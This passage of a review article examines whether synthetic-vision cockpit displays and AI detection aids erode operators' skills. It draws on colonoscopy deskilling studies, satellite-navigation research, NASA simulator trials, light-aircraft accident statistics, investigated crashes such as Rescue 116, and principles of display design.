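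These students learned from a drawn picture and then had to land by eye, which is close to the question here. But they were beginners, the graphics dated from the early 1990s, and a runway is much easier to read than a hillside. The simulator and aircraft results also disagreed, so an unaided test in a simulator may not show how well people will do outside it.

Researchers at TU Delft have studied the same problem with newer displays. *Visual and haptic augmentation for simulator-based pilot training* describes their project, running since 2016, which developed synthetic visual aids and force feedback for teaching the landing flare. The team compared novices who trained with and without these aids. In a related experiment, *Design and Evaluation of a Haptic Aid for Training*, 16 novices learned to flare, some of them with a control stick that stiffened or pulsed to correct their timing. The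 researchers then switched the aid off and also tested the novices on a landing they had not practised. Such tests measure unaided skill directly, but only after a short course of training. The Delft project left experiments with experienced pilots to future work.

### Doctors who search with an AI aid

The nearest evidence on experienced professionals who used a visual aid for months comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live video, much as a cue marks a vehicle on a landing zone.

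Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. After that, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

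Without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

The doctors did not choose when the AI was on, which removes one source of bias. But the main comparison is between two periods, and the patients also changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of these diagnostic examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients in the main comparison were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for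 sex and for whether patients were over 60, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. They did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

The results with AI switched on add to this doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found unaided before. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become worse at searching and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

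The size of the fall also varied between doctors and centres. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not a statistically significant change. Rates fell most at the centres where they started highest. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But regression doesn't explain why the average for all four centres fell, because the researchers did not choose the centres for their good results.

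Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou also said it was unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

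Even if AI caused the decline, three months is a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI, and suggest that the doctors were waiting for marks instead of searching. In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. These are all changes in habit, which might reverse much faster than a true loss of skill. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and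 asked for rigorous trials.

### Later colonoscopy results

A prospective trial followed in 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.)

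| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, Budzyń and colleagues | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced, Pedersen and colleagues | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced, Pedersen and colleagues | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but some doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change).

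For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate, 0.69, lies outside that range, so the trial is evidence against an effect that large in this group. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have mostly ignored its marks and had little chance to become dependent on them. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm, and some of the adenomas that the Polish doctors missed may have been that small.

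Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. They tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the Polish decline may be a temporary effect that fades once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this less likely. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors used both kinds of room, yet their detection without AI did not decline, though three years of added experience could have hidden a loss. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow definite conclusions.

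The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Two other groups of experienced doctors have shown no such decline. The Polish fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is therefore a reason to test whether pilots lose skill, but a weak basis for predicting that they will.

Colonoscopy also resembles only one part of reading terrain, the search for obstacles, so it is weak evidence about judging height, slope or closure speed. Doctors who use AI still look at the live image, as a pilot does with an augmented reality overlay, so they keep practising on the real scene. Someone who drives a closed armoured vehicle by a computer-drawn view would get no such practice, but a pilot who uses synthetic vision mainly in cloud still looks at the real ground in clear weather.

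### Drivers who follow satellite navigation

With satellite navigation, people no longer need to recognise landmarks or match a map to the ground. In a 2020 study of 50 regular drivers, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that those who had used satellite navigation more in their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way through virtual environments without it.

That correlation might arise because people who get lost easily have more reason to buy a navigation device. Dahmani and Bohbot therefore retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more steeply. The heavier users had not said they had a poor sense of direction, which counts against the idea that bad navigators choose the device. But people can misjudge their own sense of direction, and with 13 drivers only a correlation stronger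 than about 0.55 would be statistically significant. A change of job or failing health, for example, could also have made a driver both use the device more and remember places less well.

Experiments avoid the problem of people choosing for themselves whether to use the device, but they have been short. In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes using a satellite navigation device, a paper map, or their memory of an earlier walk along the route. Those with the device walked further and stopped more often than the others. Compared with people who had already walked the route, they also made larger errors in judging directions and drew less accurate sketch maps.

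This shows that people learn less about a place while following a device, but not that they become worse at learning places. A driver may learn little about a town from a week of following the device's directions and still learn the next town well from a map. To show a lasting loss of ability, researchers would have to randomly assign people to navigate with or without the device for months, then test everyone without it somewhere new.

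For pilots, this kind of loss is more plausible than losing the ability to judge height, because they rely on a moving map to navigate on every flight. Several of the 747 pilots studied by Casner and colleagues lost track of their position without the map, which is consistent with this.

### Why constant guidance can hold back learning

Research on learning movements suggests why an aid can help during practice but do harm later. Suppose a student learns to descend with a symbol that shows the correct path. When the aircraft drifts low, the symbol moves at once and the student corrects. The student flies well, but never has to notice from the look of the ground that the aircraft is low. Without the symbol, the student can still move the controls but no longer knows when to. Psychologists call this the guidance effect.

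In 1997 Richard Schmidt and Gabriele Wulf studied how continuous on-screen feedback affected people learning to make a precise movement with a lever. During practice, people who saw the feedback did better than people who did not. They did worse in a later test without feedback, so the practice results alone would have made the feedback seem more helpful than it was.

Gradually reducing guidance can keep much of its benefit. Carolee Winstein and Schmidt reported in 1990 that learners who were told their results after only half of their attempts, often at the beginning and rarely towards the end, did about as well in practice as those told after every attempt. A day later, without feedback, they did better. Learners seem to be forced to judge their own errors when feedback is missing, while they can still compare their judgement with the right answer on other attempts.

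Moving a lever is much simpler than flying a helicopter, and Wulf and Charles Shea argued in 2002 that results from simple skills often don't carry over to complex ones, where beginners may need frequent guidance to make any progress. The landing experiments partly support this, since guidance over a plain scene did help students in the aircraft. The effect also concerns people who are still learning, so it gives no direct reason to expect that a pilot who already reads terrain well will lose the ability by flying with a display.

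### Losing the skill or never learning it

An expert who has lost a skill and a trainee who never acquired it can get the same score. Suppose two pilots each correctly classify 60% of landing sites as safe or too steep. One scored 85% five years ago, before using a synthetic view. The other trained with a synthetic view and has never scored higher than 60%. Because people usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it, a few hours of practice might bring the first pilot back to 80%, while the second would need a full course of instruction.

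Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the same distinction for people who supervise AI agents. They warn that users may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts. They argue this from other research, and there is less evidence from trainees who learn with visual aids than from experts. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials from October 2026, notes that every trial measured detection with the AI switched on. None of the trials tested the trainees afterwards without it.

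Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, did make that comparison, though not in a randomised trial. Three doctors had trained with AI and three without, each on at least 500 colonoscopies. The researchers then compared the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did without AI after training. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to look more carefully.

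The difference is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients would suggest, because the patients belong to only six doctors. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had beaten all three of the others, chance alone would separate the groups that completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Still, the result shows that an aid need not stop trainees from learning, and it might teach them what to look for. A detector that marks poles could likewise teach a student pilot to look for poles as a sign of wires.

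### A study that could settle it

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a long-term study that would link records of people's work to repeated tests of how well they check it unaided. A terrain version could follow helicopter pilots who already fly well by eye and are about to get a synthetic view with marked obstacles.

The researchers would randomly assign the pilots to three groups. The first would use the display on every flight, the second on alternate days in clear weather, and the third only in poor visibility, because withholding a safety aid in fog would be wrong. All the pilots would take unaided tests before getting the display and again after 6, 12 and 24 months. Two years is long enough for a slow decline to show, and the early tests would show a quick change of habit like the one suspected in Poland.

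The study would need a manageable number of pilots. If it tested each pilot only once, it would need about 64 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. If it tested pilots at the start and end, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the starting score would remove about half of the variation and reduce the number needed to 33 per group. Three groups of 40 would allow for dropouts.

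| Part of the skill | Unaided test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Call out the height over ground with no trees or buildings | Error in metres |
| Slope | Classify landing sites as safe or too steep | Share correct, with dangerous errors counted separately |
| Closure speed | Slow to a hover over a marked point | Distance from the point, and how late the pilot starts to slow down |
| Landmarks and map | Mark the aircraft's position on a paper map | Distance from the true position |
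| Search | Report wires and other obstacles along a new route | Share found, false reports, and where the pilot looked |

The pilots should take most of these tests in a real helicopter in clear air, with the display off and a safety pilot aboard, because the landing students' results in the simulator and the aircraft did not match. Tests involving collision courses or unmarked wires would have to stay in the simulator. The routes must be new each time, and the scorers should not know which group a pilot is in. Repeated tests also give pilots practice, so some in each group should take only the first and last tests.

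Counting false reports matters because a pilot can report fewer obstacles without having become worse at seeing them. Suppose a pilot reports 80% of real wires and reports a wire in 20% of scenes that have none. Two years later, the pilot reports 60% of real wires and makes false reports in 8% of scenes without wires. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say "yes". By its standard calculation, the pilot's ability has hardly changed (1.68 before and 1.66 after), but the pilot has become more cautious about reporting. Instruction could correct that without retraining the pilot to see wires.

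After the last test, every pilot would get two hours of unaided practice and then take one more test. It would suggest lack of practice or changed habits if scores recovered quickly, and a deeper loss of skill if they stayed low. Student pilots would need a parallel experiment. They would be randomly assigned to train with the display always on, always off, or gradually faded, and then tested without it a year after they qualified.

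If only the pilots who always use the display decline, the display is the likely cause, and flying without it on alternate days is enough to prevent the loss. If all three groups decline equally, the researchers would have to look for a cause the groups share, such as a change in routes or in the amount of low flying.

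## Do these displays make operation safer overall?

A display that reduces its users' attention, and perhaps their skill, can still be worth having if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Synthetic vision is mainly meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without realising the danger. Such crashes made up over 30% of fatal accidents in commercial aviation worldwide when NASA began testing synthetic vision as a way to prevent them.

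### A mountain in the cloud

*Flight Simulator Evaluation of Synthetic Vision Display Concepts to Prevent Controlled Flight* (Arthur, Prinzel and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment with 16 pilots in a Boeing 757 simulator. Fifteen were commercial transport pilots and one was a NASA research pilot, and each flew alone. They made 21 approaches and departures at a mountain airport in Colorado, with nothing visible outside. On the 22nd run, the researchers turned the departure guidance by about one degree without telling them, so that it led into a peak. Twelve pilots had synthetic terrain for this run, on either the main instrument display or a head-up display, and four had a conventional main display. All 16 also had a map with coloured terrain warnings and a side view of the ground ahead.

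All 12 pilots with synthetic terrain noticed the mountain and avoided it. On average, they noticed it 54 seconds before they would have hit it, when it was nearly four kilometres away. Of the four pilots with the conventional display, three flew into the mountain and the fourth passed within 18 metres of a peak without noticing. If the display had made no difference and four of the 16 pilots were going to fail anyway, the chance that all four would have the conventional display is 1 in 1,820.

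However, the conditions favoured synthetic vision. The researchers had switched off the spoken terrain warnings, which sounded even on the safe route. The warning map was also red on the safe route, because its coarse database omitted the notch between two peaks that the pilots were flying towards. By the last run, pilots had seen the red area many times without coming to harm. The side view showed the mountain clearly, but none of the four pilots acted on it. Most of those with synthetic terrain checked the side view only after the main picture made them suspicious.

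Pilots also flew the approach more accurately with synthetic terrain, with typical sideways errors of 19 to 25 metres instead of 81. But those displays included a tunnel to follow, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. Stark (2004), in *Pilot Performance and Eye Movement Activity with Varying Levels of Display Integration*, found that a synthetic view helped 16 commercial pilots hold their path when workload was low, but the benefit was less evident when workload was high.

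A later pair of experiments tested a hazard that the display showed and one that it did not. In *Evaluating the Effects of Dimensionality in Advanced Avionic Display Concepts for Synthetic*, Alexander, Prinzel and colleagues gave 12 airline pilots routes that led into terrain. This time everyone avoided it, including the pilots with conventional displays. But the two pilots who had no synthetic terrain on either screen cleared the ground by an average of only 83 metres. On the approach, those with the fullest synthetic displays responded about four minutes before they would have hit the terrain. The times are rough because only two pilots used each combination of displays.

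In the other experiment, 24 flight instructors flew with a faulty tunnel that ran through a communications tower. The tower was visible outside but missing from the display. Ten pilots flew through the tower, and six of them never mentioned it. Every pilot had a tunnel, so the experiment can't show how many would have hit the tower without one.

### Adding a live image

Combining synthetic vision with a live sensor image should help with objects missing from the database. Bailey, Kramer and Prinzel tested this in *Crew and Display Concepts Evaluation for Synthetic / Enhanced Vision Systems*, with 12 two-person crews flying simulated approaches to Reno. On some approaches, the flying pilot's head-up display began with database terrain and switched to a simulated infrared image between 600 and 500 feet above the airfield. On others, it showed infrared throughout. The second pilot had a separate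 screen and, in some conditions, could choose how to blend the two pictures.

The flying pilots rated their awareness highest with the combined picture and a tunnel, and the extra imagery did not noticeably add to their workload. When the researchers put a baggage cart on the runway, 11 of the 12 crews did not see it, although the infrared image showed it and reached about four times as far as the naked eye. The one pilot who saw the cart did so through the window. On a later approach, all 12 crews saw a fire engine in the same place, nearly always through the window. Eleven broke off the landing, and the twelfth flew over the fire engine and landed beyond it.

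The flight symbols on the head-up display largely covered the vehicles. The second pilot's screen showed the vehicles more clearly, but by then the second pilot was usually looking outside for the runway lights, as the procedure required, so a second person in the cockpit gave little protection against the cart. Every crew had the infrared image near the ground, so the trial does not show whether crews without it would have done better or worse.

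The live image was more useful for revealing errors in position. On some approaches, the researchers shifted the synthetic scene and guidance sideways by 15 or 23 metres. Crews remarked on the shift about 70% of the time, mostly because the guidance symbol pointed to one side of the runway in the infrared image. Every crew continued the landing, corrected its path and touched down near the centreline. Pilots noticed when the runway was in the wrong place because they were already looking for it, whereas they were not looking for a cart.

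### How many hazards must a display show?

Whether a display reduces the total number of missed hazards depends on how many of them it shows. The following calculation is only an illustration. It takes miss rates of 0.22 without a display and 0.45 with one, from the pooled data on highway-in-the-sky displays and events outside the window, and applies the higher rate to hazards that the display leaves out. It also assumes that pilots miss 2% of the hazards that it shows. If *s* is the share of hazards shown, the display lowers total misses when

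0.02*s* + 0.45(1 − *s*) < 0.22

which means that *s* must be more than about 53%.

| Share of hazards shown | Misses per 100 hazards with the display | Misses per 100 without it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34 | 22 |
| 53% | 22 | 22 |
| 90% | 6 | 22 |

The threshold depends on these assumptions. If pilots missed 10% of the hazards shown instead of 2%, the display would have to show 66% of all hazards. A better display might also raise the threshold, because pilots who find that it shows nearly everything may look outside less. If they then missed 70% of the hazards it didn't show, the threshold would be 71%.

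In cloud, a pilot without a display fails to see almost every mountain, and looking out of the window doesn't help. Any correct terrain picture reduces the number of missed hazards, even if it is incomplete. On a runway in clear air, the hazards are mostly vehicles and other aircraft, and a terrain database may show almost none of them. The same display can therefore make the descent through the mountains safer but the landing more dangerous, if the pilot watches it instead of looking outside. The calculation also counts all missed hazards equally, although hitting a mountain usually kills everyone aboard and hitting a baggage cart may not.

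### Accident rates with electronic displays

Real accidents involve factors that simulators leave out, such as tiredness, bad planning and the choice of whether to fly at all. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared light aircraft that had electronic flight displays ("glass cockpits") with light aircraft that had dials. The 8,364 aircraft in the study, built between 2002 and 2006, had 266 accidents between 2002 and 2008, 62 of them fatal. The figures below come from the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), from a review of the full study in AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010), and from flight instructor Max Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*.

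| | Electronic displays | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006 and 2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Share of accidents that were collisions with terrain | 16% | 8% |
| Typical use | Longer trips, more instrument flying | More flight instruction, shorter flights |

The total accident rate per flight hour was about the same in both groups, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with electronic displays. The NTSB concluded that the new displays had not yet improved safety as expected, and attributed part of the problem to a lack of equipment-specific training.

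Most of the difference could come from how people used the aircraft. A student who damages an aircraft by bouncing a landing at low speed usually survives, but hitting a hill in cloud is usually fatal. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because the pilots in the accidents with electronic displays had more flight hours and higher qualifications. Weather alone doesn't explain the whole difference either, because the fatal rate was higher with electronic displays in both good and bad weather. But the rates are based on few accidents, and AeroSafety World notes the large margin of error.

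The study also compared electronic displays with dials, and an electronic display may show only the same instruments in a new form. Because the study did not compare cockpits with and without a terrain picture, the doubled share of terrain collisions is not a result about synthetic vision.

In 2012 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) published a larger analysis. According to General Aviation News (2012), it found that electronic displays had a "negligible" effect on accidents, and that the type of aircraft mattered more. Among aircraft with at least 200 horsepower, newer models had a fatal accident rate over 60% higher than comparable older ones, partly because they probably flew more at night and in cloud. The analysts had no flight hours for each model, so they counted accidents per aircraft per year, which makes an aircraft that flies twice as much look twice as dangerous.

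### Flying in worse weather

Pilots may respond to a safer aircraft by making more dangerous flights. This is called risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risk, which offsets some or all of the protection. For example, a pilot who would once have stayed on the ground in low cloud may take off because the screen will show the hills.

The evidence for this in aviation is indirect. General Aviation News (2007) reports an earlier study in which weather played a part in nearly 45% of fatal accidents in aircraft with electronic displays, compared with 16% in the light-aircraft fleet as a whole. The higher share could reflect risk compensation, but it could also rise because the displays prevent other kinds of accident. For example, if 16 of every 100 fatal accidents involve weather and a display halves the other 84, weather then accounts for 16 of 58, or 28%, even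 though pilots fly in the same weather as before. The study found that some features of the new cockpits, such as moving maps and fuel management, had helped to reduce other kinds of accident.

The manufacturers' trade association unintentionally gave some support to the idea of risk compensation. Responding to the NTSB study, it objected that the board had not considered how electronic displays had themselves led to longer flights, according to a quotation in Aviation Safety magazine. It meant this as a defence of the displays, since longer flights bring different risks. But if the displays caused pilots to make those flights, the extra risk is one of their effects. Bruce Landsberg of AOPA's safety foundation, quoted in AOPA's *NTSB studies glass cockpits and safety*, attributed the difference to the "mission", meaning that owners used these aircraft for more demanding trips. But people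 who already planned such trips may have bought the better-equipped aircraft.

The two explanations lead to different statistics. Suppose a pilot's risk of a fatal accident is 4 per 100,000 hours in cloud and 0.5 in clear air, and the pilot spends 5% of the time in cloud. The overall rate is about 0.68. A new display cuts both risks by a fifth, to 3.2 and 0.4, but the pilot now spends 20% of the time in cloud, so the overall rate rises to 0.96. An analyst who compared only flights in similar weather would correctly find that the display made flying safer, while one who compared the pilot's whole record would correctly find about 40% more risk.

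To separate the explanations, researchers would have to record the same pilots' decisions to fly or stay home before and after they got the display. Neither the NTSB nor AOPA did this. The Minnesota snowplough team came closer when it found that people drove too fast with a lane display in a simulator.

Regulators sometimes trade safety for access. Since January 2004, for example, the FAA has let pilots use enhanced flight vision to descend below the usual minimum height, so aircraft can land in weather that would otherwise send them elsewhere. A fair safety comparison would therefore compare these landings with the diversions and cancelled flights they replace, as well as with landings in clear air.

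### Warnings that come late, or not at all

Terrain warnings have a longer record than synthetic vision. In the NASA report on the mountain test, Arthur and colleagues cite figures for controlled flight into terrain from 1988 to 1993. In 40% of the crashes involving aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, the warning came late or the crew responded wrongly. In another 16%, there was no warning. These systems could not detect terrain ahead of the aircraft, and airlines reported hundreds of false or unnecessary warnings.

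These percentages describe only crashes. When a warning prevents a crash, the flight never enters the accident record, so the figures do not mean that crews mishandled 40% of warnings.

Even a crew that responds to a warning at once may have too little time. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali in Colombia when the captain entered "R" in the flight computer to select a radio beacon. The computer selected a different one, 132 nautical miles away, and the aircraft turned off course. The captain had not confirmed the new path on the map display. He remarked that something did not look right, but the crew kept descending. The warning sounded 12 seconds before impact. The crew did not retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that reduce lift and add drag, and had not been trained to do so.

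Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a terrain database and can give about 60 seconds' notice, but they also give more unwanted warnings. Crews at Hageland, an Alaskan airline, were allowed to fly as low as 500 feet above the ground, which the warning system treated as dangerous. In a simulation of a Hageland flight that crashed in 2016, the system gave warnings almost continuously. NTSB investigators concluded that the crew had probably switched the warnings off for most or all of the actual flight.

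According to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, pilots had also switched off the warnings before crashes at Aleknagik in 2010, Saint Mary's in 2013 and Juneau in 2015. AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* describes the practice as common in mountains. Pilots have a reason to do it, because a warning that sounds throughout every normal flight gives them no information, just as the red area on NASA's warning map could not be used to tell the safe route from the one into the mountain. But with the warnings off, pilots also get no alert when they really are about to hit terrain.

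### Two investigated crashes

On 25 June 2015, a floatplane carrying eight cruise passengers hit a mountain near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing them and the pilot. Cloud probably hid the mountain, and rain and mist reduced visibility. The usual route passed two nearly identical mountains before turning west, but the pilot turned after the first. The aircraft pitched up sharply in the last two seconds, which suggests that the pilot saw the mountain only then.

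The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Promech Air, Inc., de Havilland DHC-3, N270PA, Ketchikan, Alaska* (2017) describes a crash in which the cockpit had an electronic display that could show the terrain and warn of it, but investigators found the warnings switched off. The report also lists limitations in the display's older software and terrain database among the safety issues. The board mainly blamed the pilot's decision to continue into cloud, the pressure to get passengers back to their ship, and a company culture that tolerated flying in bad weather. The pilot had less than two months' experience of these tours. No flight recorder survived to show whether he was using the terrain picture, so the crash is better evidence that a display can fail to prevent an accident than that it can cause one.

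Reliance on electronic information is clearer in the loss of Rescue 116, an Irish Coast Guard helicopter, on 14 March 2017. The crew of four were flying to refuel on the west coast at night in poor weather. The autopilot brought the helicopter down to 200 feet above the sea, and the helicopter then hit Black Rock, an island with a lighthouse, killing all four.

During the descent, the commander asked the co-pilot to confirm that the radar and the terrain warning system showed a clear path. The co-pilot replied, "you are clear ahead on 10 mile range", according to Flight Safety Australia. But the island was missing from the warning system's database. The aviation news service AIN (2017) reports that the moving map could show the island in detail or not at all, depending on which chart the crew had selected. The printed route guide did list the lighthouse and its height. The Journal reports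 that a crew member in the back identified an island about 13 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it.

The final report of Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit, *Sikorsky S-92A, EI-ICR Black Rock, Co. Mayo, Ireland 14 March 2017* (2021), makes 42 safety recommendations and includes a section on automation bias. According to The Journal (2021), the investigators identified the probable cause as a combination of poor weather, the helicopter's low altitude and the crew's unawareness of a 282-foot obstacle on their path, and listed 12 contributory factors.

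This crew checked before they went lower, so "complacency" is a poor word for what they did. Their check failed because the database had a gap that they did not know about. The Irish Times' *Rescue 116 report criticises navigational issues that contributed to crash* reports that a pilot had pointed out the missing lighthouse by email in 2013, and that investigators found no evidence that any of the eight people told about it had followed it up.

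### A live view with the wrong depth

A picture can contain every object and still mislead by showing objects at the wrong distance. The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker refuels other aircraft through a boom, a rigid telescoping pipe that an operator steers into a small opening on the receiving aircraft. Operators on older tankers look out of a window at the back, but KC-46 operators see the boom and the other aircraft only on a screen, which shows camera images rather than a scene drawn from a database or by a learned model.

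Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46’s New Remote Vision System Likely Delayed Until 2026* reports that operators have hit receiving aircraft with the boom while trying to connect. They had trouble judging depth, and direct sunlight washed out or blacked out the black-and-white picture. Some also had headaches and eye strain. In 2019 General Maryanne Miller, then head of Air Mobility Command, named two remaining problems, poor sharpness and "depth plane compression" (Host, 2019). The picture gave operators the equivalent of 20/50 vision, so they had to be 20 feet from a detail that a person with normal sight could see at 50.

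Compressed depth makes distances along the line of sight look shorter than they are. If the picture shrank them by a fifth, an opening five metres beyond the tip of the boom would look four metres away. A pilot avoiding a mountain could tolerate an error of that size, because the right response is to turn away well before reaching it. A boom operator has to make contact gently at an exact point, and has no window to check the picture against. NASA's good results with terrain pictures are therefore weak evidence about displays for tasks that need precise distances, such as refuelling or setting a helicopter down beside a wall.

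A replacement with better cameras, colour and a new three-dimensional display was originally due in 2023. By May 2026 the Air Force expected to start fielding it in early 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Plan Vows Readiness Boost but Vision System Slips to 2028*. Boeing (2026) announced in June that the first phase of flight tests had confirmed the new cameras' performance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46’s New Remote Vision System Completes Initial ‘Non-Contact’ Testing* reports that the boom did not touch another aircraft in those tests, so they could not show whether operators now judge the last few metres correctly.

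## How can displays and crew procedures limit complacency?

The crew of Rescue 116 checked their terrain display before they descended, but it did not show that the database had a gap. Designers can make a display's weak points visible or have the system warn of them, and operators can train crews on failures and assign someone to look outside. All of these measures require money or attention, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

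### Marking what is measured, stored or guessed

A generated view may mix ground that a sensor is measuring now, ground from an old survey, and ground that a learned model has filled in. A designer can distinguish them visually, for example with solid shading for live measurements, a plain grid for stored terrain and hatching for the model's estimates. A helicopter pilot choosing between two patches of sand would then have a reason to prefer the measured one. But pilots have to learn the marks, which also cover part of the picture. Some of NASA's pilots mistook the lines of a fishnet grid for roads or rivers, so new textures need testing.

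The age of the data matters most for moving objects. If a laser scanner maps a landing zone just before dust hides it, a truck driving at 5 metres a second could be 60 metres from its displayed position twelve seconds later. The display could show the scan's age, or fade vehicles as their positions go out of date. A date is less useful on a stored database, because an obstacle that nobody entered will be missing from the newest edition too.

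A study of another kind of cockpit aid provides some good evidence for showing uncertainty. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 flight instructors an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and suggest a response. Each instructor flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

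A terrain picture, though, could have a different confidence reading for every patch of ground, whereas an icing aid needs only one. The readings also have to be accurate, and a learned model can assign high confidence to wrong output in conditions missing from its training data. Developers can test for this by checking whether about 90% of the patches marked as 90% certain are correct, in fog as well as in clear air.

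### Warning of a mismatch

A system can compare the stored terrain with live sensor readings and warn when they disagree, rather than leaving the comparison to the pilot. A NASA system did this with a radar altimeter. The designer has to choose how large a disagreement triggers the warning. A low threshold catches small errors but also triggers warnings for treetops and sensor noise.

Because serious database errors are rare, even a good monitor may give mostly false warnings. Suppose one approach in 10,000 has a dangerous error, and the monitor catches 95% of them but gives a false warning on one approach in 1,000. Pilots would then get about ten false warnings for each real one. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Pilots who did the same would ignore about nine in ten real warnings.

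If the monitor warned only after a mismatch had lasted two seconds, it would give fewer false warnings, but an aircraft on approach travels about 140 metres in that time. The monitor is also automated, so pilots may come to rely on it and check the picture less themselves. They would then lose protection against errors that its sensors can't detect.

### Clearing the view

Symbols can hide an object completely. At 600 metres, a symbol half a degree wide covers about 5 metres of runway, enough to hide a truck seen from behind. In the NASA trial where 11 of 12 crews missed a baggage cart, the flight symbols largely covered it. Removing symbols near the ground would uncover the runway, but the pilot may need them to land accurately. Drawing outlines instead of solid shapes is a compromise that also lets pilots see whether the drawing lines up with the scene. Crews in that trial often noticed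 a sideways shift because they could see the runway behind the guidance symbol.

Chinichian and Palm (2026), in *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality*, recommend keeping overlays away from the centre of the view where hazards are likely to appear. Their company has used augmented reality in industry, and they warn that a drifting overlay can mask the object it should highlight. They cite tests in which commercial tracking systems had an average position error of about 17 metres in an area of 1,600 square metres. They write that factories have no widely adopted standard for testing whether overlays make people miss hazards.

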